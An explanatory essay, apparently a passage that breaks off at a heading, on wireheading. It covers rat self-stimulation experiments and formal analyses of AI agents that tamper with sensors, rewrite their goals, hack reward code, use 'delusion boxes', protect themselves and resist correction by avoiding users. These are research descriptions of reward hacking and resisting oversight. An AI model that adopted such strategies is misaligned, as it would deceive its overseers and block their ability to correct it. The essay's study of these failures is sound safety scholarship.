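# Can a Wireheaded AI Still Pursue Long-Term Expansion? Reward Corruption and Goal Stability

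## What is wireheading, and what would it mean for a wireheaded AI to expand?

Wireheading is a failure in which an artificial agent gets its top score by corrupting the scoring instead of achieving what the score was meant to measure. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, compares it to turning up a counter in the agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is, without improving anything in the outside world.

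People who accept that this could happen disagree about what the agent would do next. An agent that already has the highest possible score seems to have nothing left to do. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports the belief that any machine able to understand and change itself would counterfeit its own reward and stop doing anything useful. But his list of dangers also includes a machine that kills people to keep control of its reward channel, and another that converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also says that stable wireheading "could plausibly require asserting control over all existing infrastructure".

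If we picture a wireheaded AI as an addict in a stupor, it seems bound to sit idle. But if it plans ahead and has future reward to lose, idleness looks like a mistake. The difference matters because, as AISafety.info notes, an AI that simply stopped would be harmless, while a powerful one that acted to keep people from interfering would not.

### The rats and the word

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner were implanting electrodes in rats' brains at McGill University when one electrode missed its target. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had last received a shock. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery, and in later experiments the animals could control the current themselves.

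*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes experiments in which rats pressed a pedal to receive a shock to the brain. Each shock lasted at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get another. When the pedal delivered no current, rats that had explored the box pressed it about five times an hour or less. With an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, they often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

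The rats did neglect other needs, too. In a 1956 *Scientific American* article, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds describes a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. He put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms and gave it the stimulation halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food.

The word "wirehead" comes from the science fiction writer Larry Niven. His novella "The Organleggers" appeared in January 1969 and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), an investigator in the story finds an old friend starved to death in an armchair, grinning, after weeks alone in his apartment.

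Much of the intuition that a wireheaded machine would sit still probably comes from the corpse in Niven's story. The rats' behavior fits that intuition poorly, because they worked to get stimulation. Hungry rats that ran a maze for it averaged over 100 seconds on the first run of the first day and 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth. In another test, Olds made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats running for stimulation put up with far more pain in their feet than starved rats running for food.

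The rats pressed so often partly because they had to press again for every half-second of current. When the experimenter switched the current off, the first rat to use the pedal tried it about seven times and went to sleep. Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed down sharply on a 24-hour schedule, which Olds took for satiation, but he found nothing like it in rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus. So even in rats, there was no single answer to whether direct reward makes an animal idle. A capable AI might also foresee that someone could later disconnect the equipment that delivers its reward, which a rat cannot do.

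### A robot, a camera and a score

Most of the vocabulary needed for the machine case fits into one example. A robot cleans the floor of an office. A camera on the ceiling photographs the floor once a minute, and a program gives the robot 1 point if the image shows no litter and 0 if it shows some. The points are *rewards*, and the rule that assigns them is the *reward function*. In the usual set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the robot does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

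return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward now, r₂ the reward one minute later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A robot that earned 1 point every minute forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99 and 10 if γ is 0.9. The *planner* is the part of the robot that predicts what would follow from each course of action and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Saying that a robot "wants" something means only that its planner ranks futures with that thing above futures without it.

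Suppose cleaning keeps the floor clear 60% of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, cleaning is then worth about 60. The robot could instead spend ten minutes earning no reward while it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, then collect 1 point a minute ever after. That plan is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90, so a planner that maximises return will choose it. With γ at 0.9, cleaning is worth 6 and the photograph plan roughly 3.5, so the robot keeps cleaning, but only because it discounts later rewards more heavily.

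A *utility function* is broader than a reward function. It ranks whole histories or outcomes, and it need not involve reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reinforcement learning as the special case in which the utility at each step equals the reward just received. A designer could instead try to give the robot a utility function over states of the floor. The photograph would then not raise the robot's utility, because the litter would still be there.

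Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two designs using Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that gives its user any pleasant delusion they like. A reward maximiser would enter the device, while an agent whose utility concerns the real world would stay out. But the second design requires somebody to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world. That may be very hard for a goal like making people happy, or for a neural network whose internal states nobody can read.

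### Where the corruption can strike

The taped-up photograph is a case of *input tampering*, in which the robot falsifies the observations or reward signal it receives but keeps the same goal and planner. Everitt and Hutter formalise this by separating the inner reward from the observed reward. The inner reward is the true value of the present state, as an honest judge would report it. The observed reward is what the agent receives after the inner reward passes through a "delusion function", which is part of the state of the world and can be altered by the agent's actions. Without tampering, the function leaves the reward unchanged. Once the photograph is taped up, the function returns 1 whatever the inner reward is. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid in which one tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as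 about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language safely handles.

In *goal rewriting*, the robot changes its own code rather than tampering with the camera. It replaces the function by which it judges outcomes with one that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues, in their self-modification paper, describe a chess program that plays through a text interface and discovers a bug in it. Instead of a move, the program submits a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". Its utility is then at its maximum, and it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

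Something close to this has happened on a small scale. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program of the late 1970s that could revise its own heuristics and goals, sometimes changed its rules overnight so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's description, in which the program found that it could meet the new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night, and shut itself off.

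In *expectation tampering*, the agent corrupts its forecasts. Reinforcement learners commonly keep a running estimate of the return they can expect from each situation, and a capable planner also has beliefs about its own safety, such as how likely a caretaker is to notice the tape and remove it. The robot could overwrite the estimate so that every situation reads as 100, or overwrite the belief so that it expects the caretaker never to come. Yampolskiy argues more generally that a machine able to alter itself could change its memory and its model of the world as well as its reward function. A robot with a false forecast may still seek reward, but its planner now compares plans using estimates that no longer reflect what would happen.

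The same edit can be either input tampering or goal rewriting, depending on how the planner uses the thing edited. Suppose a robot edits its scoring program, which runs on a computer down the hall. If the planner aims for high numbers from that computer, the edit has falsified a signal, but the robot's goal is unchanged and the computer still matters to it. If the planner itself uses the program to compare possible futures, the edit has changed the robot's goal. For the question of expansion, the goal the planner pursues after the edit matters more than which file the robot changed.

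### Rival uses of the word

Researchers use "wireheading" for different subsets of these cases. Everitt and colleagues use it only for subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and state that it "is not a form of self-modification". By their definition, the chess program with its "return 1" is an example of what they call hedonistic self-modification, not wireheading.

Five years later, a different team at DeepMind and the Australian National University, again led by Everitt, defined wireheading differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for tampering with the reward function's source code or output. It lists the rats as an example and treats falsifying the function's input as a separate problem. Yampolskiy's definition is much broader. It covers all of these and many human habits,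 including drug use, cheating on exams and counterfeiting money.

The distinction matters because results about one sense of "wireheading" don't carry over to another. The 2016 self-modification paper proves that an agent of a certain design will not make harmful changes to its own goal, but says in a footnote that the proof doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to give high rewards. A reader who took "wireheading" in Yampolskiy's sense could easily think the theorem had solved the whole problem. Discussing expansion requires the broad sense, with the kind of corruption named each time.

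*Reward hacking* is broader still. It means scoring well on a task in a way the designers did not intend, whether or not the scoring process is intact. Suppose the robot sweeps all the litter under a desk. The camera works and the program counts correctly, but the rule rewards a clear image when the designers wanted a clean room. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself.

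If the robot nudges the camera a few degrees so that the dirtiest corner drops out of view, it is hard to say whether the robot has gamed the rule or broken the instrument. Everitt and colleagues suggest a usable test in the 2021 paper. The people who set up a reward function assume that certain conditions will hold, for instance that nobody edits the code, and an agent tampers with the function when it makes one of those conditions fail. By extension, the nudge counts as tampering if the designer assumed the camera would stay fixed.

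The distinction affects the remedy, since a better rule can deal with litter under the desk, but no rule helps against an agent that controls how the rule is read. It also affects behaviour. The robot that hides litter has to keep hiding it as more arrives, so its score still depends on the floor. Once the photograph is up, the score depends instead on the tape, the power supply and the caretaker.

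### What would count as expansion

An agent *expands* when it keeps acquiring resources, space or control far beyond what it needs for its immediate operation. A robot that recharges its battery and replaces the tape when it peels is not expanding, but it would be if it bought the local power company so that the camera never lost power.

A *survival agent*, whose only aim is to keep its own code unchanged and running, can look similar from outside. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues describe this as the worst outcome of goal rewriting. The agent cares only about lasting long enough to go on enjoying its false reward, and it might be hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus. A virus lasts by spreading, so an agent that aims only to survive can expand as a by-product. They also allow for a milder outcome, in which the agent doesn't care whether anybody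 shuts it down, and they leave open which conditions lead to which.

Expansion is also different from pursuing the original task. A robot that leases the building next door because it wants more floors to clean is expanding, but it hasn't wireheaded. A wireheaded robot with a photograph over its lens might keep sweeping and look diligent, but only so that nobody inspects the camera.

Long-term expansion also requires a planner that gives enough weight to distant rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per minute, a reward one day away counts for about half a millionth of a reward now, so a robot with that discount factor has almost no reason to plan for next week, let alone the next century. To pursue expansion over years, a planner needs a γ extremely close to 1, or a utility function that favours the near future less heavily.

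Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a capable agent would corrupt its goal at all. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent's present goal gives it a reason to protect that goal from change. If he is right, this counts against rewriting the goal, but not obviously against placing a photograph over a lens. The second question is what the agent would still want once the corruption had happened, however it happened. This question naturally applies to an agent with a delusion box, a device in the theoretical literature that lets an agent program its own observations.

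## Would an agent that can rewrite its goal keep it?

An agent that can edit its own code could give itself a goal it has already met. But it would use its current goal to decide whether to make that edit. Omohundro bases his argument for goal stability on this point in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 lecture.

Omohundro starts with edits that would benefit a capable system. A faster algorithm improves the system's performance at every later step, so the total gain is large. A change to the goal also affects every later step, so the total loss, judged by the old goal, can be just as large. A system that can predict this will study itself closely before it changes anything. It also has reason to keep a clear record of its goal, because later versions of it will make edits too. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and takes a suggestion from an arsonist. If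 the agent adopts the goal of burning books, it will work against its old goal rather than just stop pursuing it.

The argument assumes an agent with a definite goal, and Omohundro gives a separate reason to expect one. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and a rival can exploit it. According to a standard theorem of economics, an agent that avoids such vulnerabilities behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro thinks a system that could inspect its own structure would repair these vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them, provided the repair didn't take too many resources. This reasoning supports a tendency at most, and it is the more speculative half of his case.

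Omohundro (2007) concludes in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all systems able to rewrite their goals will guard against changes to their utility functions and against corruption of whatever measures their utility. The second conclusion depends much more on how the designer wrote the goal. Suppose a chess machine keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function is to make that number as big as possible, it has good reason to raise the number directly and stop playing. If its utility function is instead about the games themselves, it can predict that a version of itself that only raises the count would win no more games, and reject the edit.

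Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function is a physical object. An agent whose goal is to maximise the time its stored utility function reads zero should overwrite the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. And an agent in conflict with a rival might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show the rival its new code as a deterrent. In the revenge case, the agent rewrites its utility function because doing so serves the function it already has, so even an agent that cares only about its present goal may change its code.

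### Three ways to value a future self

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of the three agent designs they considered. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have from the next step on. The agent can choose any utility function at any step, which is more control than a real system could have. This makes a reassuring result more useful, because if an agent with unlimited power over its own goal leaves the goal alone, an agent with less power should do so too.

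The main example is a chess program with a bug that lets it set its utility to "return 1". Its initial utility function equals the last reward it received. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it compares a future in which it keeps its goal with one in which it doesn't.

Write u₁ for the utility function the program has now, u₂ for the one it will have after its next action, and so on. Write h₁ for everything that has happened in the world by the end of the present step, h₂ for everything by the end of the next. Each utility function gives a number between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The three designs value a course of action as follows:

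Hedonistic: E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

Ignorant: E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

Realistic: E\*[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. E is the average over futures in which the agent's current policy chooses every action. E\* is the average over futures in which each action comes from the policy the agent actually has at that time.

A *hedonistic agent* judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant agent* judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if editing itself would not change its behavior. A *realistic agent* also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts what its edited self would do.

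Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and the chess program averages a utility of 0.6 per step with its present goal. Keeping the goal then has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 under all three formulas. If the program changes its utility function to "return 1", every later step counts as 1 under the hedonistic formula, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic program therefore rewrites its goal.

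The realistic program predicts how its rewritten self would play. That self would get full utility from any move, so it would have no reason to pick good ones. Suppose it would average 0.1 a step by the original goal. Rewriting is then worth about 1, so the program keeps its goal. The ignorant program calculates a value of 6 whether or not it rewrites, because it assumes it would play the same way afterward.

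### Why the theorems hold

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results don't depend on the numbers. By their Theorem 14, installing "return 1" at every step is optimal for the hedonistic agent, whatever has happened so far. No utility function in the model can give more than 1 per step, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that maximum. The theorem holds whatever world actions the agent takes alongside the edits, so the chess program could resign every game and still be optimal.

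Everitt and colleagues note that the same result holds even if a hedonistic agent correctly predicts how its edit will change its behaviour, because it would still score that behaviour by the new function. They see this danger in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent tries to maximise whatever score it receives at each step.

The ignorant agent has no motive either to rewrite its goal or to keep it. Theorem 15 compares two plans that differ only in one edit, with the same behaviour in the world. The agent's beliefs about the world and its utility scores don't depend on its past edits, and it expects its present policy to choose all later actions in both cases. It therefore predicts the same histories with the same scores, so the two plans tie. An agent that breaks such ties arbitrarily may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues also count physical damage as self-modification,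 as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant planner would ignore how that damage affects its later decisions.

Theorem 16 is the formal version of Omohundro's claim. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have chosen:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

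Here π₁ is the first policy, πₜ is the policy in use at step t, h is the history so far, and Q₁ is the realistic value of an action under u₁.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at some later step is still optimal but chooses a successor that would act suboptimally after at least one possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this flaw makes the expected value of handing over lower than that of keeping the original policy. An optimal policy would not choose such a successor, so any successor it chooses must also be optimal.

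A realistic agent can still change its code, for example by installing something faster or adopting a policy that would do badly in situations it will never reach. But every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, makes only changes that are harmless by the agent's original goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, and Everitt and colleagues note that this also holds for ignorant agents.

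Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic formula is just expected performance measured by the original goal. How far the theorem should reassure a designer depends mostly on the assumptions that the agent knows what each of its edits will do and that nobody else edits it. If both hold and the planner uses the realistic formula, Omohundro was right about goal rewriting.

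### When the goal is the reward itself

The chess program's utility function is the reward it receives, so the program may still tamper with its input. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in the footnote on altering the chessboard program. With the same invented numbers, suppose the program hacks the board software to send a reward of 1 at every step. Its current utility function then assigns 1 to every step, and the hack is worth close to 10. A realistic chess program could therefore refuse to change its utility function to "return 1" but still hack the board, using the same formula for both decisions.

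Goal stability doesn't protect anyone in this case. It may make things worse, because the program that hacks the board still has a working planner and still ranks futures by the reward it will receive.

Everitt and Hutter, in their companion paper of 2016, show where the difference enters. For a single decision, a reward-maximising agent gives an action a the value

Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

while an agent with a utility function over states of the world gives it the value

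Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Here s is a state the action might lead to, r is the reward the agent might then receive, and each sum runs over all the possibilities. Only the first formula contains r, so only the reward maximiser can gain from a corrupted sensor.

No agent sees the state of the world directly, though. It has only its actions and observations, and a photograph over the lens corrupts the observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) suggested that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then apply its utility function to that model.

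Suppose the office-cleaning robot worked like this and was considering taping up a photograph. With a good model of the floor, the litter and the camera, it would predict that the photograph would produce a clean image while litter kept piling up below. It would therefore give the plan a low score when deciding whether to carry it out.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts, using his model of the world, that the drug would stop him from valuing his health and his relationships. He values them now, so he counts the change as a loss. The comparison applies to goal rewriting as much as to false perception, since the drug would change what he wants.

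A drawback of Hibbard's proposal is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model it applies to. The designer can only supply specifications, such as a description of litter, for the agent to match to structures in whatever model it learns. If the agent matches a specification to the wrong structure, it will pursue the wrong thing.

The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard accepts this, but replies that an agent with a bad model faces much simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair if the agent's model is equally good throughout, but weaker if the agent understands most of the world well and misunderstands the one thing its goal refers to, because it could then avoid shooting itself and still be fooled by a convincing fake.

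Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, describes a continuum between simple rewards and rewards that depend on beliefs. The neural circuit that makes sugar taste good to an animal is a very crude model of the world, and it doesn't distinguish a good artificial sweetener from sugar. A richer model can take account of the word "artificial" on the packet. If he is right, Hibbard's defence gets stronger as the agent's model improves.

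In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues find two further conditions. The agent's history has to contain enough evidence to tell success from failure, because a belief can't include information the agent never received. The utility function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a model records 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function that reads only the first number would now score a dirty floor higher than a clean one. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to protect its model as well as its goal. That reason would also count against expectation tampering, at least where the corrupted belief is part of the model the goal refers to.

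Everitt and Hutter tried to avoid writing the utility function by hand. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know. They prove that, without restrictions, this agent ranks actions exactly as a reward maximiser does, so they limit the actions it may take. The agent has one forecast of the reward it will receive in a given state, and another of the reward that would match the state's true utility, based on its beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action could lead to.

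Suppose the robot is almost certain it will receive a 1 after taping up the photograph, but thinks there is only, say, a 30% chance that the resulting state deserves one. These probabilities differ, so the robot is not allowed to use the tape. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this restriction values actions by the state of the world, not by the reward signal. They leave open how to give an agent beliefs that reliably meet the conditions of the proof.

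### Following the motive through a diagram

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues ask more generally when an agent has a reason to tamper. They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares represent an agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else, while arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Even if such a path exists, the agent may still have no reason to influence it.

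For an ordinary reinforcement learner, one path runs from its present action to the reward function it will have at the next step, and from there to its next reward. *Current-reward-function optimisation* removes that path. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. If S₂ is the next state of the world and Θ₁ stands for the settings of the present reward function, the change is from

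R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

to

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

The agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function, so changing its future reward function can't directly raise those scores.

The agent's future reward function can still matter indirectly, because it shapes the agent's future actions, which change the world, and the current function scores the result. An agent that takes this into account is the realistic agent under a new name. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only motive it can have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. The assumptions are that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, carries no information about what the world will do next, and scores states of the world rather than the function the agent has at the time.

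Omohundro's exceptions fit this analysis well. An agent that wants its stored function to read zero violates the requirement that the function score only the world, and one that shows a rival that it values revenge violates the requirement that the function work only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a friendlier version of the second case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

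A designer can cut the indirect path too, by making the agent plan as if it would remain in control of all its future actions whatever happened to its reward function. Such an agent has no motive to change or protect the function. Neither version stops the agent from putting a photograph over the lens, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this approach with Hibbard's.

### The same motive resists correction

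The choice between the two versions matters most when the original goal was a mistake. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on two other squares.

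An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays optimally sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. An agent that preserves its present reward function avoids the user and the squares that set the rewards, and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always be in control does nothing to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. These results were derived for an optimal agent of each kind, not measured in trained systems.

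As we would expect from Theorem 16, the rock-gatherer treats the user's correction like any other edit to its goal. Suppose gathering rocks is worth 6 to it, and the future after correction is worth only 1 because its corrected self would gather so few. It should then accept any loss smaller than 5 to keep away from the user. The same comparison that stopped the chess program from writing "return 1" would also lead it to stop its programmers from fixing a bad goal.

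Everitt and colleagues had already listed this in 2016 among the drawbacks of realistic agents, along with two less obvious ones. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually may stop itself from learning, since further learning would change its current goal. And an agent meant to explore may remove its tendency to do so, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. The agent hasn't wireheaded in any of these cases. So if a machine resists its programmers, they can't tell from that alone whether it has corrupted its reward or is faithfully pursuing the goal they gave it.

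The agent that accepts correction also has weaknesses. It judges the future by its present reward function and, like the ignorant agent, assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues warned that such an agent might damage itself. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues presented a very similar indifference as a safety feature, because it leaves the user free to step in. But an agent that is indifferent to the user changing its reward function is also indifferent to a hardware fault or an intruder changing it. The 2021 paper therefore makes the choice of design depend on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

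Designers may sometimes make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that two common learning algorithms treat later changes to the agent differently. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for those changes, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at the next step, may naturally ignore them.

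One way to loosen the trade-off is to treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed reward function that the agent can't alter. In the grid, such an agent, if it trusts the user, goes straight to the user to find out what to gather. Under assumptions like those above, its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. That could still go badly, since the agent might get information by interrogating the user forcefully. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that the user can switch the learning off if it causes trouble.

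### Yampolskiy's objection

Yampolskiy reviewed the case for goal stability before Everitt and colleagues proved their theorems. He acknowledged a consensus that agents that can predict the consequences of modifying themselves would avoid wireheading, but concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

Yampolskiy and Omohundro agree that locking the goal away does not solve the problem. Lenat fixed Eurisko by separating its reward function from the code it could modify, and Yampolskiy expects similar measures to work for machines below human level. But he thinks a superintelligent machine would break the lock or get someone else to break it. Similarly, Omohundro argues that a system given a revulsion against changing its own source code could still build another agent to run the changed code. If they are right, a stable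 goal has to come from the way the agent evaluates its options, and Yampolskiy doubts that this will be enough.

Part of Yampolskiy's doubt is about whether an agent can foresee what changing its goal would do. In a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows what it does and doesn't want people killed. Yampolskiy replies that someone who finds a pill doesn't know what it does. An agent can only predict the effect, and at best its prediction is probably right. If it judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, one decision in a hundred would still be wrong. He concludes that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go wrong as soon as it was turned on.

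That arithmetic overstates the danger. Most of a machine's decisions would not be about rewriting its goal, and some of its errors would be refusals of harmless edits. An agent can also reject an edit it isn't sure about. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is even stricter, changing itself only after proving that the change is useful by its present utility function. But Yampolskiy is right that Theorem 16 assumes foresight no real agent will have, and even rare errors could build up over many rounds of self-modification. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the foresight assumption an important next step.

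Yampolskiy also has an argument that doesn't rely on mistakes. An agent that fully understood its own design might realise that, whatever its utility function, its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general. It could then swap its present goal for an easier one. This describes the hedonistic agent. A realistic agent's formula assigns no value to satisfying whatever goal it will have later, and understanding the formula would not change that.

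The reply works only for an agent whose planner uses the realistic formula, and Yampolskiy gives reasons for caution about that. He says that the reinforcement learners of his day do wirehead, because they optimize only the reward signal. He attributes human wireheading to the lack of an explicit reward function, and argues that people become harder to tempt as their commitment to a goal grows. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. He contrasts Gandhi and Mother Teresa with people who turn to drugs after achieving fame. Still, a system that acquired its goals through training might also lack a single utility function that it applies consistently, and its designers could not then use Theorem 16 to predict which edits it would refuse.

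## What does an agent still want once it controls its own reward?

A chess program that hacks its board still plans for future reward. Ring and Orseau studied such agents in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) and concluded that, under certain conditions, they would devote themselves to staying alive.

Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it in full. Ring and Orseau use it because only an agent with unlimited computation is certain to find the best strategy, and studying such an agent helps in reasoning about the limits of real ones. They change only its utility function and its *horizon function*, which determines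 how much each future step counts.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put a device between the agent and the world. Everything the world sends has to pass through this *delusion box* before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. If oᵉ is what the world sends and d is the agent's program, the agent observes

o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d passes everything through unchanged. From then on, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a program for the box to run at that step. The box stands for any means of controlling one's own inputs, such as putting a photograph over a lens or installing new software in the reward hardware. The agent has to learn that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident of this as their arguments require.

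Their *reinforcement-learning agent* gets its utility from the reward in its latest observation, a number from 0 to 1. It counts the next m steps equally and ignores everything after them. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to set the reward to 1.

Write P for the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ for the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box is there and no less than 0 if it isn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The last term is generous, since it assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

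P > Pr̄ + 1 − P

P(2 − r̄) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9. For the office robot that keeps its floor clear 60% of the time, it is about 71%. An agent without the generous assumption would switch sooner. If it expected to earn r̄ honestly whether or not there was a box, it would use the box once P exceeded r̄, so the thresholds in the first two cases would be 50% and 90%.

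So an agent that gets more reward without the box has to be more confident in the box before it stops doing its intended task. This is a weak defence, though. Hibbard points out that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, and the threshold is below 1 for any r̄ below 1. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine wouldn't help either. Its proofs would rely on its present utility function, which is the reward.

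### Three other agents

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It judges success by its observations alone, so it can have the box play the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. If this sequence takes n steps and reaching the goal honestly takes a larger number, l, the agent will use the box, at the latest, when P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. For example, if faking success takes one step and achieving it takes five, the threshold is 1/16, so a 7% probability would be enough.

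The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The world is hard to predict, but the box can produce the same observation forever, so this agent uses it too. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer errors learning that its world contains a box than learning exactly which world it is in. It switches to using the box as soon as it thinks one more likely than not to exist, which can happen before it understands much else.

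The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can within m steps, so it prefers observations it can't predict. Many possible worlds contain a box, and the agent can't learn which of them it lives in from the output of a program it wrote itself. It has to observe the real world, so it avoids using the box constantly. Ring and Orseau consider this agent the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended, and suggest that it may be the best basis for a general AI.

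That recommendation needs qualifying. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the knowledge-seeker prefers the world to the box only if the box can't generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent can't predict the world. Otherwise, the agent could have the box toss coins and keep getting results it can't predict. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a later version that doesn't count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But this version still seeks only information, so its utility function gives it no concern for the people it might study. It also keeps its interest in the world, which an agent with a satisfying delusion might lose.

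Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments, which Hibbard agrees are not complete proofs. He also points out that the results apply only to agents whose utility depends on observations alone. As a counterexample, he describes a world with three on-off variables that cycle through seven settings, with a 1% chance of a slip at every step. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It could use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, but it chooses not to because its guesses about the third variable would get worse as the slips built up.

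Hibbard adds that this motive depends on the slips. In a world that never slipped, an agent that had learned the cycle would gain nothing by watching. So his agent keeps watching because it needs the information, not because it values the truth.

### A wirehead that can still see

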